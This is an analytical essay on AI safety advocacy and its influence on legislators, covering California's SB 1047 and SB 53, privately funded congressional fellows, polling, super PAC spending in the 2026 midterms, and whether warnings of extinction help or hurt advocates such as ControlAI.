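When Senator Scott Wiener amended the bill in August 2024, Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained the changes to the public on the Action Fund's behalf. In a press release from Wiener's office, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action urged Governor Newsom to sign the bill and "hold Big Tech accountable". Without this help, Wiener's staff would have had to find the time and outside supporters to do both jobs.

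The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund among the sponsors of SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By then the drafters also had an official report to implement, written by experts Newsom had convened after the veto.

Wiener might well have introduced an AI bill without any sponsors. The sponsors more likely influenced how ambitious and technical the first bill was, and whether his office, which had many other subjects to cover, kept working on it for two years. Their help got SB 1047 through both houses, but it was less useful to the governor, who didn't need anyone to draft or defend a bill.

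### Fellows in congressional offices

Congress has no formal equivalent of California's bill sponsorship system, but outside organisations supply its offices with technical staff. TechCongress, which began in 2016, places technologists in members' offices. The Horizon Fellowship places emerging-technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The fellows work for their host offices, but the programme or its donors pay them.

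These donors became controversial in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen Horizon fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics said the foundation was using the fellows to shift lawmakers' attention from present harms, such as biased algorithms, to speculative catastrophes. They also suspected that the rules it favoured, such as licences for advanced models, would protect the leading developers, to which the foundation had ties. Horizon replied that it had not set up the programme to pursue any policy agenda. Two months later Politico reported that Google and Microsoft were among the companies helping to fund AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific association, so the same objection applied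 to industry money.

The subsidy model helps to separate two questions in this dispute, whether funding a fellow leads a member to do more on AI and whether the fellow tilts what the bill says. A fellow who can draft an AI bill in 40 hours, where a generalist would need 120, saves the office 80 hours, as the safety group did in the example above. The member will probably do more on AI as a result, even if the fellow is neutral and nobody instructs them. The funding therefore serves a foundation that wants Congress to give AI more attention. The defence is stronger on the second question, because the office picks the fellow, assigns the work and can reject the advice.

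Hall and Deardorff similarly argue that lobbying in general can lead legislators acting in good faith to devote more effort to the concerns of whoever can afford to help them. Disclosure is a partial remedy. California's bill analyses name a bill's sponsors, so an opponent can ask what the sponsors wanted. The text of a federal bill does not show whether a foundation or company paid the person who worked on it.

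Both programmes were still placing people in 2026. Transformer reports that critics now object that such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. The Foundation for American Innovation instead trains mid-career staff already working in Congress or the administration, through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Hammond, who works there, told Transformer that technical talent is scarce in general and "especially on the right". Training permanent staff avoids bringing in outsiders paid by donors, but it also gives outsiders a say in what staff learn. The foundation also co-sponsors a related network for senior policymakers, which includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

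Kosar considers privately funded fellowships broadly good, especially when they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he also sees them as a symptom of a problem, and asked Transformer why Congress relies on the private technology sector for "brain power" that it could hire itself. No study has traced a fellow's work into the text of an AI law, so both the hopes and the suspicions about these fellowships are based on where fellows work and who pays them.

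### Proposals for Congress's own experts

Congress once hired that expertise itself, through the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the office's reports. The office answered some questions quickly, while its deeper studies cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. It cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer. Meta and Google together spent almost that much on federal lobbying in 2025.

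Kosar and Zach Graves proposed rebuilding the office in a 2018 paper for the R Street Institute, a think tank. Graves now thinks an equivalent would cost close to $100 million a year and would have to suit a Congress in which committees matter less than they did in the 1990s. Congress could instead expand the technology team at the Government Accountability Office, pay for more committee staff, or create an office of specialists in the costs and design of regulation. Kosar concedes that none of these would attract the people who build frontier models, but they could employ people who know far more than the average legislator.

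Money is a small part of what keeps Congress from adding expert staff. Kosar points out that Congress can fund its support agencies as it chooses and that they make up a tiny share of federal spending. Voters tend to believe that Congress already has too many staff, so few members will argue for more. Lobbyists may weaken the case further by drafting bills for free, since offices that get this help feel the shortage less. Germany's parliament kept its own technology assessment office and had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's release.

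### Whether neutral staff would displace advocates

In the invented example, the group's 80 hours were valuable because the office would otherwise have needed 120. If the office had its own specialist who could finish an AI bill in 60 hours, including 40 hours of work that only the office could do, the group could save it at most 20 hours. Neutral staff would therefore make a group's drafting and research summaries less valuable. Kroeger's finding that experienced legislators take fewer bills from groups is consistent with this.

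Other evidence suggests that neutral staff help outsiders. Ban and colleagues found that the committees that had relied most on the Office of Technology Assessment invited fewer witnesses from think tanks and universities after the office closed. KQED's *Details Hidden on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups* reports that the California Legislature's lawyers vet every bill and also unofficially draft legislation for interest groups. There, public staff have made drafting easier for these groups as well as for legislators.

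A committee with its own AI specialists needs less help writing a bill, but it can make better use of a test result or an insider's account because its staff can tell whether it is sound. In Rasmusen's terms, neutral staff make claims easier to check, which hurts lobbyists who bluff and helps those whose claims are true. Safety groups that mostly explain other people's research would probably lose access, while METR and Apollo would gain a more competent audience. Industry would lose some of the advantage it gets from having more lobbyists, though staff would still depend on developers for facts that exist only inside the companies.

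SB 1047's sponsors backed a small version of this arrangement. The text that the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April 2024 would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology and required it to give the Legislature technical advice on AI bills on request. This public division would have competed with the sponsors' own drafting service. SB 53 creates no such division, but it requires the department to advise legislators every year on whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

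## Polls, constituents and campaign money

A legislator with a well-drafted bill still has to consider how voters at home will react to it. Groups that can predict this have political information, which Bouwen's theory counts as an access good alongside technical information. Safety advocates try to supply it through opinion polls and by getting constituents to write or visit. The theory covers only information, so it leaves out campaign money, but donors may get the same meetings that experts want.

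### What polls on AI can tell a legislator

Most polls on AI favour safety advocates. Only 26 percent of voters have positive feelings about AI and 46 percent have negative ones, according to CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash*, from the Council on Foreign Relations. Brad Carson, who heads the pro-regulation non-profit Public First Action, told NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* that Carson's side had $50 million and 85 percent of public sentiment, while its opponents had $100 million and 15 percent. How strong that support looks depends heavily on what pollsters ask:

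| Poll | What respondents had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Choose between AI safety and faster development | 80% chose safety |
| NBC News, March 2026 | Weigh AI's risks against its benefits | 57% said the risks were greater |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Say how much AI and data centers affected their vote | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Pick the most important problem facing the country | 3% picked AI |
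| *New York Times*/Siena, October 2026 | Name the issue that mattered most to their vote | Under 0.5% named AI or data centers |

The last three results are probably consistent. Voters in the exit poll heard AI mentioned and could call any number of other issues major too, while voters in the *Times* poll had to think of AI unprompted and put it above the economy. Many people dislike AI, but few vote on it. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

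The names used in a poll also affect its results. In *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, Saunders reports a November 2025 finding by the pollster David Shor that seven of the largest technology companies had an average net favourability (the share who like them minus the share who don't) of +34, while "Big Tech" as a category scored −2. The comparison comes from a report by a technology trade group, which argues that hostility to the industry has lost Democrats votes and so had a reason to publicise it. But the 36-point gap shows how much a sponsor can change a poll's result by choosing its words. The Gallup question mentioned slower development as the only drawback of safety, and someone who chose safety might answer differently if the drawback were higher prices or a Chinese lead.

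Legislators know that a poll's sponsor chooses the questions, and they can learn about voters from other sources, such as their own pollsters, their mail and their last election. A national poll is also weak evidence of opinion in one district. This helps explain why citing public preferences brought no gain in Flöthe's survey.

Local polling on an upcoming vote can be worth more. In 2008 Butler and Nickerson polled more than 10,000 people in New Mexico on a spending proposal before a special session of the legislature, then gave a random half of the state's House members the results for their own districts (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*). Those members were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted. The subject was new, the vote was close, and the university researchers had no stake in the outcome. A safety group could match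 the first two conditions by polling a swing member's district on a specific clause, but to approach the third it would have to hire a neutral pollster and publish the full questions.

How candidates spend campaign money is better evidence of voters' concerns than an advocate's poll, because candidates risk losing if they misjudge voters. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, found that the House Democrats' campaign committee raised AI and data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. But most of the messages were about data centers, electricity bills and corruption, so they give a legislator little evidence of support for rules on frontier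 models.

### Letters, visits and local facts

Constituents who contact a legislator show that particular people in the district care enough to act, which a poll cannot show. In the Congressional Management Foundation's surveys of congressional staff, more than nine in ten have said that a visit from constituents would have at least some influence on an undecided member. About as many wanted to know how a bill would affect the member's own district or state, but only about one in ten said they often got this from the people who contacted them. This unmet need for local information is the more useful finding, because staff have an obvious reason to say that voters matter.

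Field experiments give some support to what the staff say. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, Bergan (2009) worked with public health groups whose supporters emailed a random selection of New Hampshire legislators about a smoke-free workplace bill, and the emails substantially changed how those legislators voted. New Hampshire legislators each represent a few thousand people and get little mail, whereas a congressional office gets far more and can easily recognise a form letter that arrives a thousand times.

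*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) describes a study by CSMaP, a New York University research centre, that used more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 to track which topics state legislators took up after others had raised them. Legislators took up topics raised by the public in their states, especially by partisans who paid close attention to state politics. They also responded to members of Congress and, to a lesser extent, local media, but the study found no substantial effect from presidents or national news outlets. The study measured attention, so it cannot show whether any legislator voted differently. Still, it suggests that a safety group would do better with fifty politically active people in a state than with a favourable story on national television, as long as it can find them in both parties.

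Carson makes a similar argument about elections. Hashim and colleagues note that gun safety and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters, but people who vote based on them can swing a close race. AI safety may have a small base of this kind. Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, raised $1.2 million on the first day of a campaign for Congress, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

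Safety advocates organise constituents in several ways. ControlAI's website helps people write to their representatives, and Encode brought actors into the SB 1047 campaign. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance, a newer political committee, draws on AI company employees and two teachers' unions. Teachers live in every district, so such a coalition has a wider reach than a policy institute in Washington.

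These groups have more trouble supplying local facts. A data center uses local water and affects electricity bills, so its opponents can tell a member exactly what it means for the district. Losing control of an AI model would affect every district, which makes the risk harder to describe in local terms. A safety group could instead tell a member which hospitals and water utilities in the district are least prepared for an AI-assisted cyberattack. That takes research in each district, so it suits groups with local members better than small expert bodies.

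### What a donation does for access

Donors get better access to legislators, and the evidence for this is stronger than for most claims about lobbying because it comes from a randomized experiment. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes how a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices in 2013 to meet some of its members in their home districts about a bill. All the proposed visitors had given money to political campaigns. The organisation told a randomly chosen third of the offices that the visitors were donors and described them to the rest only as constituents. The request was otherwise the same, so a difference in the replies must come from what the offices were told about the visitors.

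Among offices that expected donors, 12.5 percent made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available, compared with 2.4 percent of those that expected ordinary constituents. When other senior staff are included, offices that expected donors offered someone senior three to four times as often.

The percentages are small, and the comparison between them rests on about a dozen meetings. Seven out of eight offices did not send the member or chief of staff even to meet donors. The organisation approached only one party's members, who had reason to be friendly to it, and a group from the other side might have done worse. The offices did not learn how much the visitors had given or to whom, so the result shows the effect of being a donor, not of giving a large sum such as a million dollars. Kalla and Broockman also measured only access, not influence.

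The experiment implies that an AI safety group with strong technical information and no donors will often end up talking to a junior staffer, while a group with weaker information and a few local contributors reaches the person who can make a decision. Adding donors to a delegation of experts is easy, but it changes how the office sees the experts.

### The rival networks of 2026

Most of the money in the 2026 campaign went through super PACs, which may raise unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates' campaigns. Two networks dominated, and AI companies or their backers supported both.

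Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Its organisers said they had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), but months later Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* put the total at more than $75 million. Pledges that had not yet arrived probably explain part of the gap. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a pledge of a further $25 million after OpenAI staff protested.

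Public First Action supports stronger safeguards and runs one super PAC for each party and a third for both. It had raised more than $80 million by June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and in July promised another $20 million, as Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reports. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, but a non-profit that uses the gift for public education has more of its other donors' money left for campaigns. In the second quarter, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to its super PAC for Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

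The industry network started with more money but spent less. Gage counts $27.9 million from the industry side by 6 November and $44.4 million from safety groups, including Guardrails Alliance and a similar committee called Tomorrow Together. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats.

### Alex Bores and the win rates

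Much of this money went into the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stricter RAISE Act than the one Governor Hochul signed, which the network supports. Safety groups spent $15 million to $19 million on his behalf, depending on which committees each news outlet counted.

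Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him, so it is hard to credit the industry's money with the result. The industry also gained little, since Lasher promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. On election night, Lasher told the companies on both sides, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

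Outside Manhattan, both networks had high success rates. By early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. Public First Action's candidates had won every race except Bores's. These figures are nearly worthless as evidence of influence, because both groups mostly backed incumbents and other favourites. If a super PAC backed 24 candidates who each had a 98 percent chance of winning anyway, and two in even contests, it should expect 24 or 25 wins out of 26 even if its money had no effect, and Leading the Future had 25.

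Molly White's tracker of crypto and AI super PACs shows the same distortion. In *Election results*, White reports that the money achieved its aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent. But only 72 percent of the dollars went to the winning side, because a few of the most expensive races went against the super PACs. Large sums were much less reliable in competitive races than the seat count implies.

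A group may back a likely winner to earn the gratitude of someone who will be in Congress for years, and Kalla and Broockman's result suggests that this is worth something. It may also want to frighten others, and White told Michigan Public that whichever side won in Manhattan would use the victory as "sort of a threat towards other candidates". The model for this is the cryptocurrency industry, which spent over $130 million in the 2024 elections, helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, and then got a major bill through Congress. But crypto had few organised opponents and most voters had no opinion of it, while AI's backers faced better-funded opponents and a hostile public.

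### The November midterms

By the autumn, Leading the Future had mostly withdrawn from close races. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest bet was a reported $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

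On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. In a year like that, any group that opposed Republicans looks powerful. Gage sets out the results by network and warns that the money and the wave are hard to separate, but the party of each candidate goes some way towards doing it:

| Network | Result in the general election | Party of the candidates |
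|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost all three of the competitive races it chose | All three were Republicans |
| Public First | Four Democrats won; four Republicans lost and one won | Results split almost entirely by party |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Everyone they opposed lost | Nine of the ten were Republicans |

Public First's record is the most informative because it supported candidates from both parties with the same aim. If its endorsement on AI had been decisive, the Republicans it backed should have done much better. In Florida's 25th District, where the rival networks backed opposing candidates, the Democrat backed by the industry beat the Republican backed by the safety network. Safety groups had reason to celebrate, but almost all the same candidates would have won if AI had not been an issue.

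Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also concluded that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. In a panel discussion recorded two days after the vote (Hendrix, 2026, *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*), Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said people were calling it the affordability election, and Brian Chen of Data & Society put opposition to Trump first. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives AI a larger role, arguing that anger over data centers helped fuel the Democrats' victories. Both views can be right if data centers mattered mainly as an example of the rising bills and corporate favouritism that already angered voters.

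The ballot measures are the clearest evidence that an AI issue can move votes, because they listed no candidate or party. Voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 measures. But they were deciding about land, power and water in their own towns, so their votes don't show whether they think developers should test models for dangerous capabilities.

### What electoral pressure does for expertise

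Legislators' beliefs about why an election turned out as it did can matter more than the actual causes. Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write the Great American AI Act, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed AI guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Hashim expects members to fear the industry's super PACs less than before and thinks Congress may pass a law with mandatory testing in the first months of 2027, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

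This kind of pressure makes legislators want to act but doesn't show them which measures to support. Chen pointed out that every politician now claims to oppose AI in some way, and that it is unclear which measures voters would reward. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) observe in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that Democrats won with little consensus on the subject. An office that has promised rules but has no AI specialist needs help with drafting more than it did before the election, so the midterms have probably raised the value of technical information. In Hall and Deardorff's terms, more members now want to spend time on AI, and a group's free labour achieves more with each of them.

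Money can also make an office suspicious of the information that comes with it. Lasher spoke of the two networks as much the same, though one had spent millions to preserve its candidate's safety law and the other to punish the candidate for it. Because of Anthropic's gifts, opponents can easily answer any group that shares its position by saying that a developer is paying for rules that suit it. Guardrails Alliance says outright that it wants to make AI money "politically toxic", and if it succeeds, the stigma could also reach safety groups with donors at AI companies. Nobody has run Kalla and Broockman's experiment with visitors the office knows are backed by an AI company, so the size of this effect is unknown.

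The risk is greatest for organisations valued for their independence. American law bars charities such as METR from supporting candidates, and METR also has a practical reason to avoid super PACs. A committee that trusts METR's test results because it sees METR as neutral would trust them less if the people who produced them were seen to be funding campaigns. Campaign groups such as Encode can do more of the political work because legislators already expect them to take sides.

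Electoral support may also pull legislators towards other AI issues. Voters who rejected data centers gave members a reason to act on electricity prices, land use and tax breaks, which take up time that the same few staff could spend on frontier safety. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, a safety group proposing a clause on model testing may find those staff already busy with a data-center moratorium.

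## Whether warnings of catastrophe cost advocates influence

In short meetings with legislators' offices, some AI safety advocates open with the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. Others talk about cyberattacks, whistleblowers or reporting rules and leave extinction out because they expect it to make them sound like cranks. Either choice could be right, depending on the advocates' goal, since a warning that wins a meeting may not help get a clause into a bill.

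### Why warnings might do harm

A forecast of extinction is one of the hardest claims for a legislator to check, because nobody has observed the event and experts disagree widely about its probability. Rasmusen's model implies that an office unable to check such a claim may ignore it.

A failed forecast also lowers trust, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an advocate is a careful forecaster and a 40 percent chance that the advocate is an alarmist. A careful forecaster's predictions for the coming year come true 80 percent of the time, and an alarmist's 30 percent. The advocate predicts that an AI system will cause a major blackout this year, and no blackout happens. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that the advocate is careful:

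(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.12 ÷ 0.40 = 30 percent.

If the advocate's next prediction comes true, the figure recovers only to 53 percent. With these numbers, a failed prediction is stronger evidence than a correct one, so an advocate who is right half the time steadily loses credibility.

Extinction warnings work differently because a careful advocate doesn't predict extinction in any particular year. Suppose a legislator is 60 percent confident that an advocate is careful, rather than an alarmist warning of a risk that doesn't exist. If the advocate put the risk at 10 percent over a decade, or about 1 percent a year, a year without catastrophe lowers that confidence only to 59.8 percent. If the legislator remembers the forecast as even odds of disaster within the year, that confidence falls to 43 percent. Most of the lost trust comes from misremembering the forecast, which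 is likely in offices that hear about AI once a year. An extinction warning can't earn trust by coming true, but smaller events, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, can make it more believable.

Opponents can also attack the speaker instead of answering the argument. They can dismiss someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe as a "doomer", but that label is much harder to apply to someone who asks for incident reports. If one party takes up the warning, the other gains a reason to reject it. Donors have cited fear of this partisan split as a reason for caution about funding lobbying on AI risk.

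### Why they might not

Legislators seldom hear warnings of AI catastrophe, and Bouwen's theory predicts that scarce information wins access. British MPs and their staff told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear from a group concerned with the risks. When ControlAI began its briefings in December 2024, only one sitting legislator anywhere, US Representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an evaluation by two members of a volunteer network that works with the group.

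A warning of catastrophe also gives a legislator a reason to care about the rest of an advocate's agenda. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied on catastrophic risk until 2025, estimated that the average congressional staff member has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Someone with that little time may see safety plans and outside audits as paperwork unless they know what the rules are meant to prevent. If a group leaves out extinction and staff later learn that it was the group's main worry, they may wonder what else it left out.

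Advocates accused of alarmism most often reply that the people building the technology have said the same thing. The heads of the leading developers signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. By September 2026 Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were at odds with President Trump because they wanted more government oversight, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

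### Effects on access

Advocates who warn of extinction have still gained access to legislators. By May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians for ControlAI, split almost evenly between MPs, members of the House of Lords and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez first looked for people with a known interest in AI, then found that unsolicited messages to everyone else worked better than expected, as long as ControlAI kept following up. Many parliamentarians found a 45-minute briefing useful because they couldn't get the same information from their staff or their own reading.

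The number of lawmakers ControlAI had briefed grew to 279 by March 2026, and it had also briefed more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). ControlAI has since put the total at more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and the group has testified before two Senate and two House committees. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress in person over a similar period. All these figures come from ControlAI or people who work with it.

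The Center for AI Policy warned of catastrophe just as openly and wanted the government to license advanced AI. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years. They also ran eight briefings that reached more than 150 staff members, and an event where researchers demonstrated AI risks to officials, including Representative Bill Foster.

The center nevertheless closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Former staff attributed this to hiring too quickly, a lack of technical expertise, internal disagreement about the center's direction and the early departure of two founding members. They also blamed donors for demanding more proof of success from lobbying groups than from research groups, and estimated that only about 2 or 3 percent of AI safety spending goes to lobbying. Their account is partly self-defence, though it admits a good deal of fault. It doesn't suggest that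 congressional offices stopped taking meetings, but donors may have worried about how offices would eventually react, so the closure doesn't settle whether plain talk of catastrophe was a handicap.

ControlAI has had far less success with ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with industry or groups that favour it, and about one with ControlAI. The department responsible for AI held 314 such meetings with industry or groups that favour it, and none with ControlAI. The comparison is uneven, according to the evaluation, because ControlAI concentrates on ordinary parliamentarians and industry on ministers. ControlAI has also briefed the Prime Minister's office. Its warnings about extinction probably aren't the main cause of the gap, because all non-industry organisations together had only 28 AI meetings at that department,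 and most of them were presumably not talking about extinction. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37.

### Effects on public endorsement

One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly. People had told the group at the outset that no lawmaker would sign such strong wording. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, including 93 at Westminster, about 6 percent of the two Houses.

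The wording is gentler than that warning implies. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three parts:

- Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI benefits growth, science and public services, while superintelligent AI (systems more capable than people) would compromise national and global security.
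- The government should keep its promise to introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems.

A signatory therefore reports that eminent people fear extinction, without having to personally estimate the risk, and asks ministers to do what they have already said they would. The briefing likewise presented the list of names before making any argument. García Martínez also used a YouGov poll that ControlAI had commissioned, in which 87 percent of the British public wanted developers to prove that systems are safe before release. That question doesn't mention extinction, so the poll supports the third part of the statement much better than the first.

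Signing asked little of lawmakers, since it committed them to no vote or spending and set them against no group of constituents. The evaluation rates the request as demanding, and it is right that signing can be embarrassing, because a member has to explain an unfamiliar fear to colleagues and voters. Hersey (2025), in *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*, put the words "extinction risk" in the headline of a trade-press report on the signatories. The embarrassment should lessen as the list grows, because a new signatory can point to Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister who has already signed.

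Nobody made the same request for regulation to similar lawmakers without the extinction language, so ControlAI's sign-up rate can't show whether that language helped. People who accept a briefing may also be unusually open to its message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how large this effect can be. Of 89 people who attended a Harvard event on the subject and answered both surveys, 93 percent agreed beforehand that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, and 96 percent agreed afterwards. Only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates had agreed in a 2024 survey. The gap between attendees and undergraduates was many times larger than the change during the event, though the surveys were also held at different times.

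The evaluation reports a later conversion rate of 48.5 percent for ControlAI, counting only politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting. This rate may not be comparable with the earlier one in three, because the two figures may count different people. About 160 meetings at 48.5 percent would give 78 signatures, so many of the 125 signatories probably signed by email or before a meeting began.

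The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and places it at or near the top for speed. Three of them come closest to being comparable:

| Campaign | Sign-ups | Months | Sign-ups per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 | 7.8 |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 246 MPs and peers | about 66 | 3.7 |
| People's Pledge (a referendum on EU membership) | 87 MPs | about 12 | 7.3 |
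| The Big Ask (a climate law) | 412 MPs | 42 | 9.8 |

The Big Ask's signatures were easier to get because MPs only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion and Friends of the Earth had 200,000 people writing letters. The Big Ask ended in the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum. ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts, on a subject most members had never considered, so its pace is impressive. But the evaluators chose the comparison campaigns themselves, ControlAI commented on their draft, and the campaigns differ in so many ways that the table can't isolate the effect of talking about extinction.

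Politicians from several parties have also endorsed the campaign. Its Canadian version, which calls for a ban on superintelligence, has support from Conservative and Bloc Québécois MPs and from senators, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. In Britain, the signatories include the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell and the Conservative Desmond Swayne.

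### Effects on the text of laws

The campaign has produced proposals but no law. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment to a government cyber security bill, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, defined by the likelihood of large-scale disruption to infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. Ministers would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

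Later that year Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that members' own bills rarely become law in Britain because they get little parliamentary time and most lack government support. The ban would cover systems that could seriously damage national security by getting round or disabling the human authorities responsible for it.

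In both texts the drafters turned a warning about extinction into the language of national security, for practical reasons. A court or a minister can decide whether a power station has failed, but would struggle to decide whether an AI model might one day end the human race. The national security wording made the amendment usable, though the warning about extinction may have persuaded MPs to sign it.

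The Center for AI Policy's record supports the same conclusion. Its former staff say that three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills, including changes that gave a safety office wider powers and protected the financial independence of safety officials. They also say that the center endorsed about a dozen bills and that three sponsors quoted it in press releases. They list no progress on the licensing system that the center most wanted. An office could accept small drafting changes without ever accepting the argument about extinction, and Hall and Deardorff's subsidy model would predict that such changes succeed mainly with offices that already wanted stronger oversight.

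References to catastrophe don't necessarily keep a bill from becoming law. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, which deals explicitly with catastrophic risk, after vetoing the more demanding SB 1047. A company can plan much more easily for a catastrophe defined by a number of deaths or a level of damage than for "extinction," so that word is more useful in speeches than in legislation.

### Experiments on framing

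No published experiment appears to have tested how warnings of catastrophe affect legislators or their staff. Schiff and Schiff came close by emailing stories to state legislators, but none of the stories described a catastrophe. Surveys such as *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) record what officials think, not how a particular message would change their minds. The experiments that do test such warnings use members of the public.

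The largest study tests the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

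Reading headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such disasters by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. A later, larger experiment found no such drop. Participants in every group still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, so an advocate who opens with extinction starts with the claim listeners find less likely.

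Hoes and Gilardi's finding eases one worry about the public, but it may not apply to legislatures. A person can worry about two things at once, while a legislative office has limited staff hours. Critics of extinction warnings could therefore be right about committees even if they are wrong about voters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the finding leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

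Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction messages have failed to produce lasting public pressure. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. That advice makes sense for a group that wants constituents to write letters, but it is less clearly right for a private briefing, where the advocate has 45 minutes to explain an unfamiliar idea and needs to persuade only one person. People worried about job losses will also ask legislators for rules about jobs rather than extinction.

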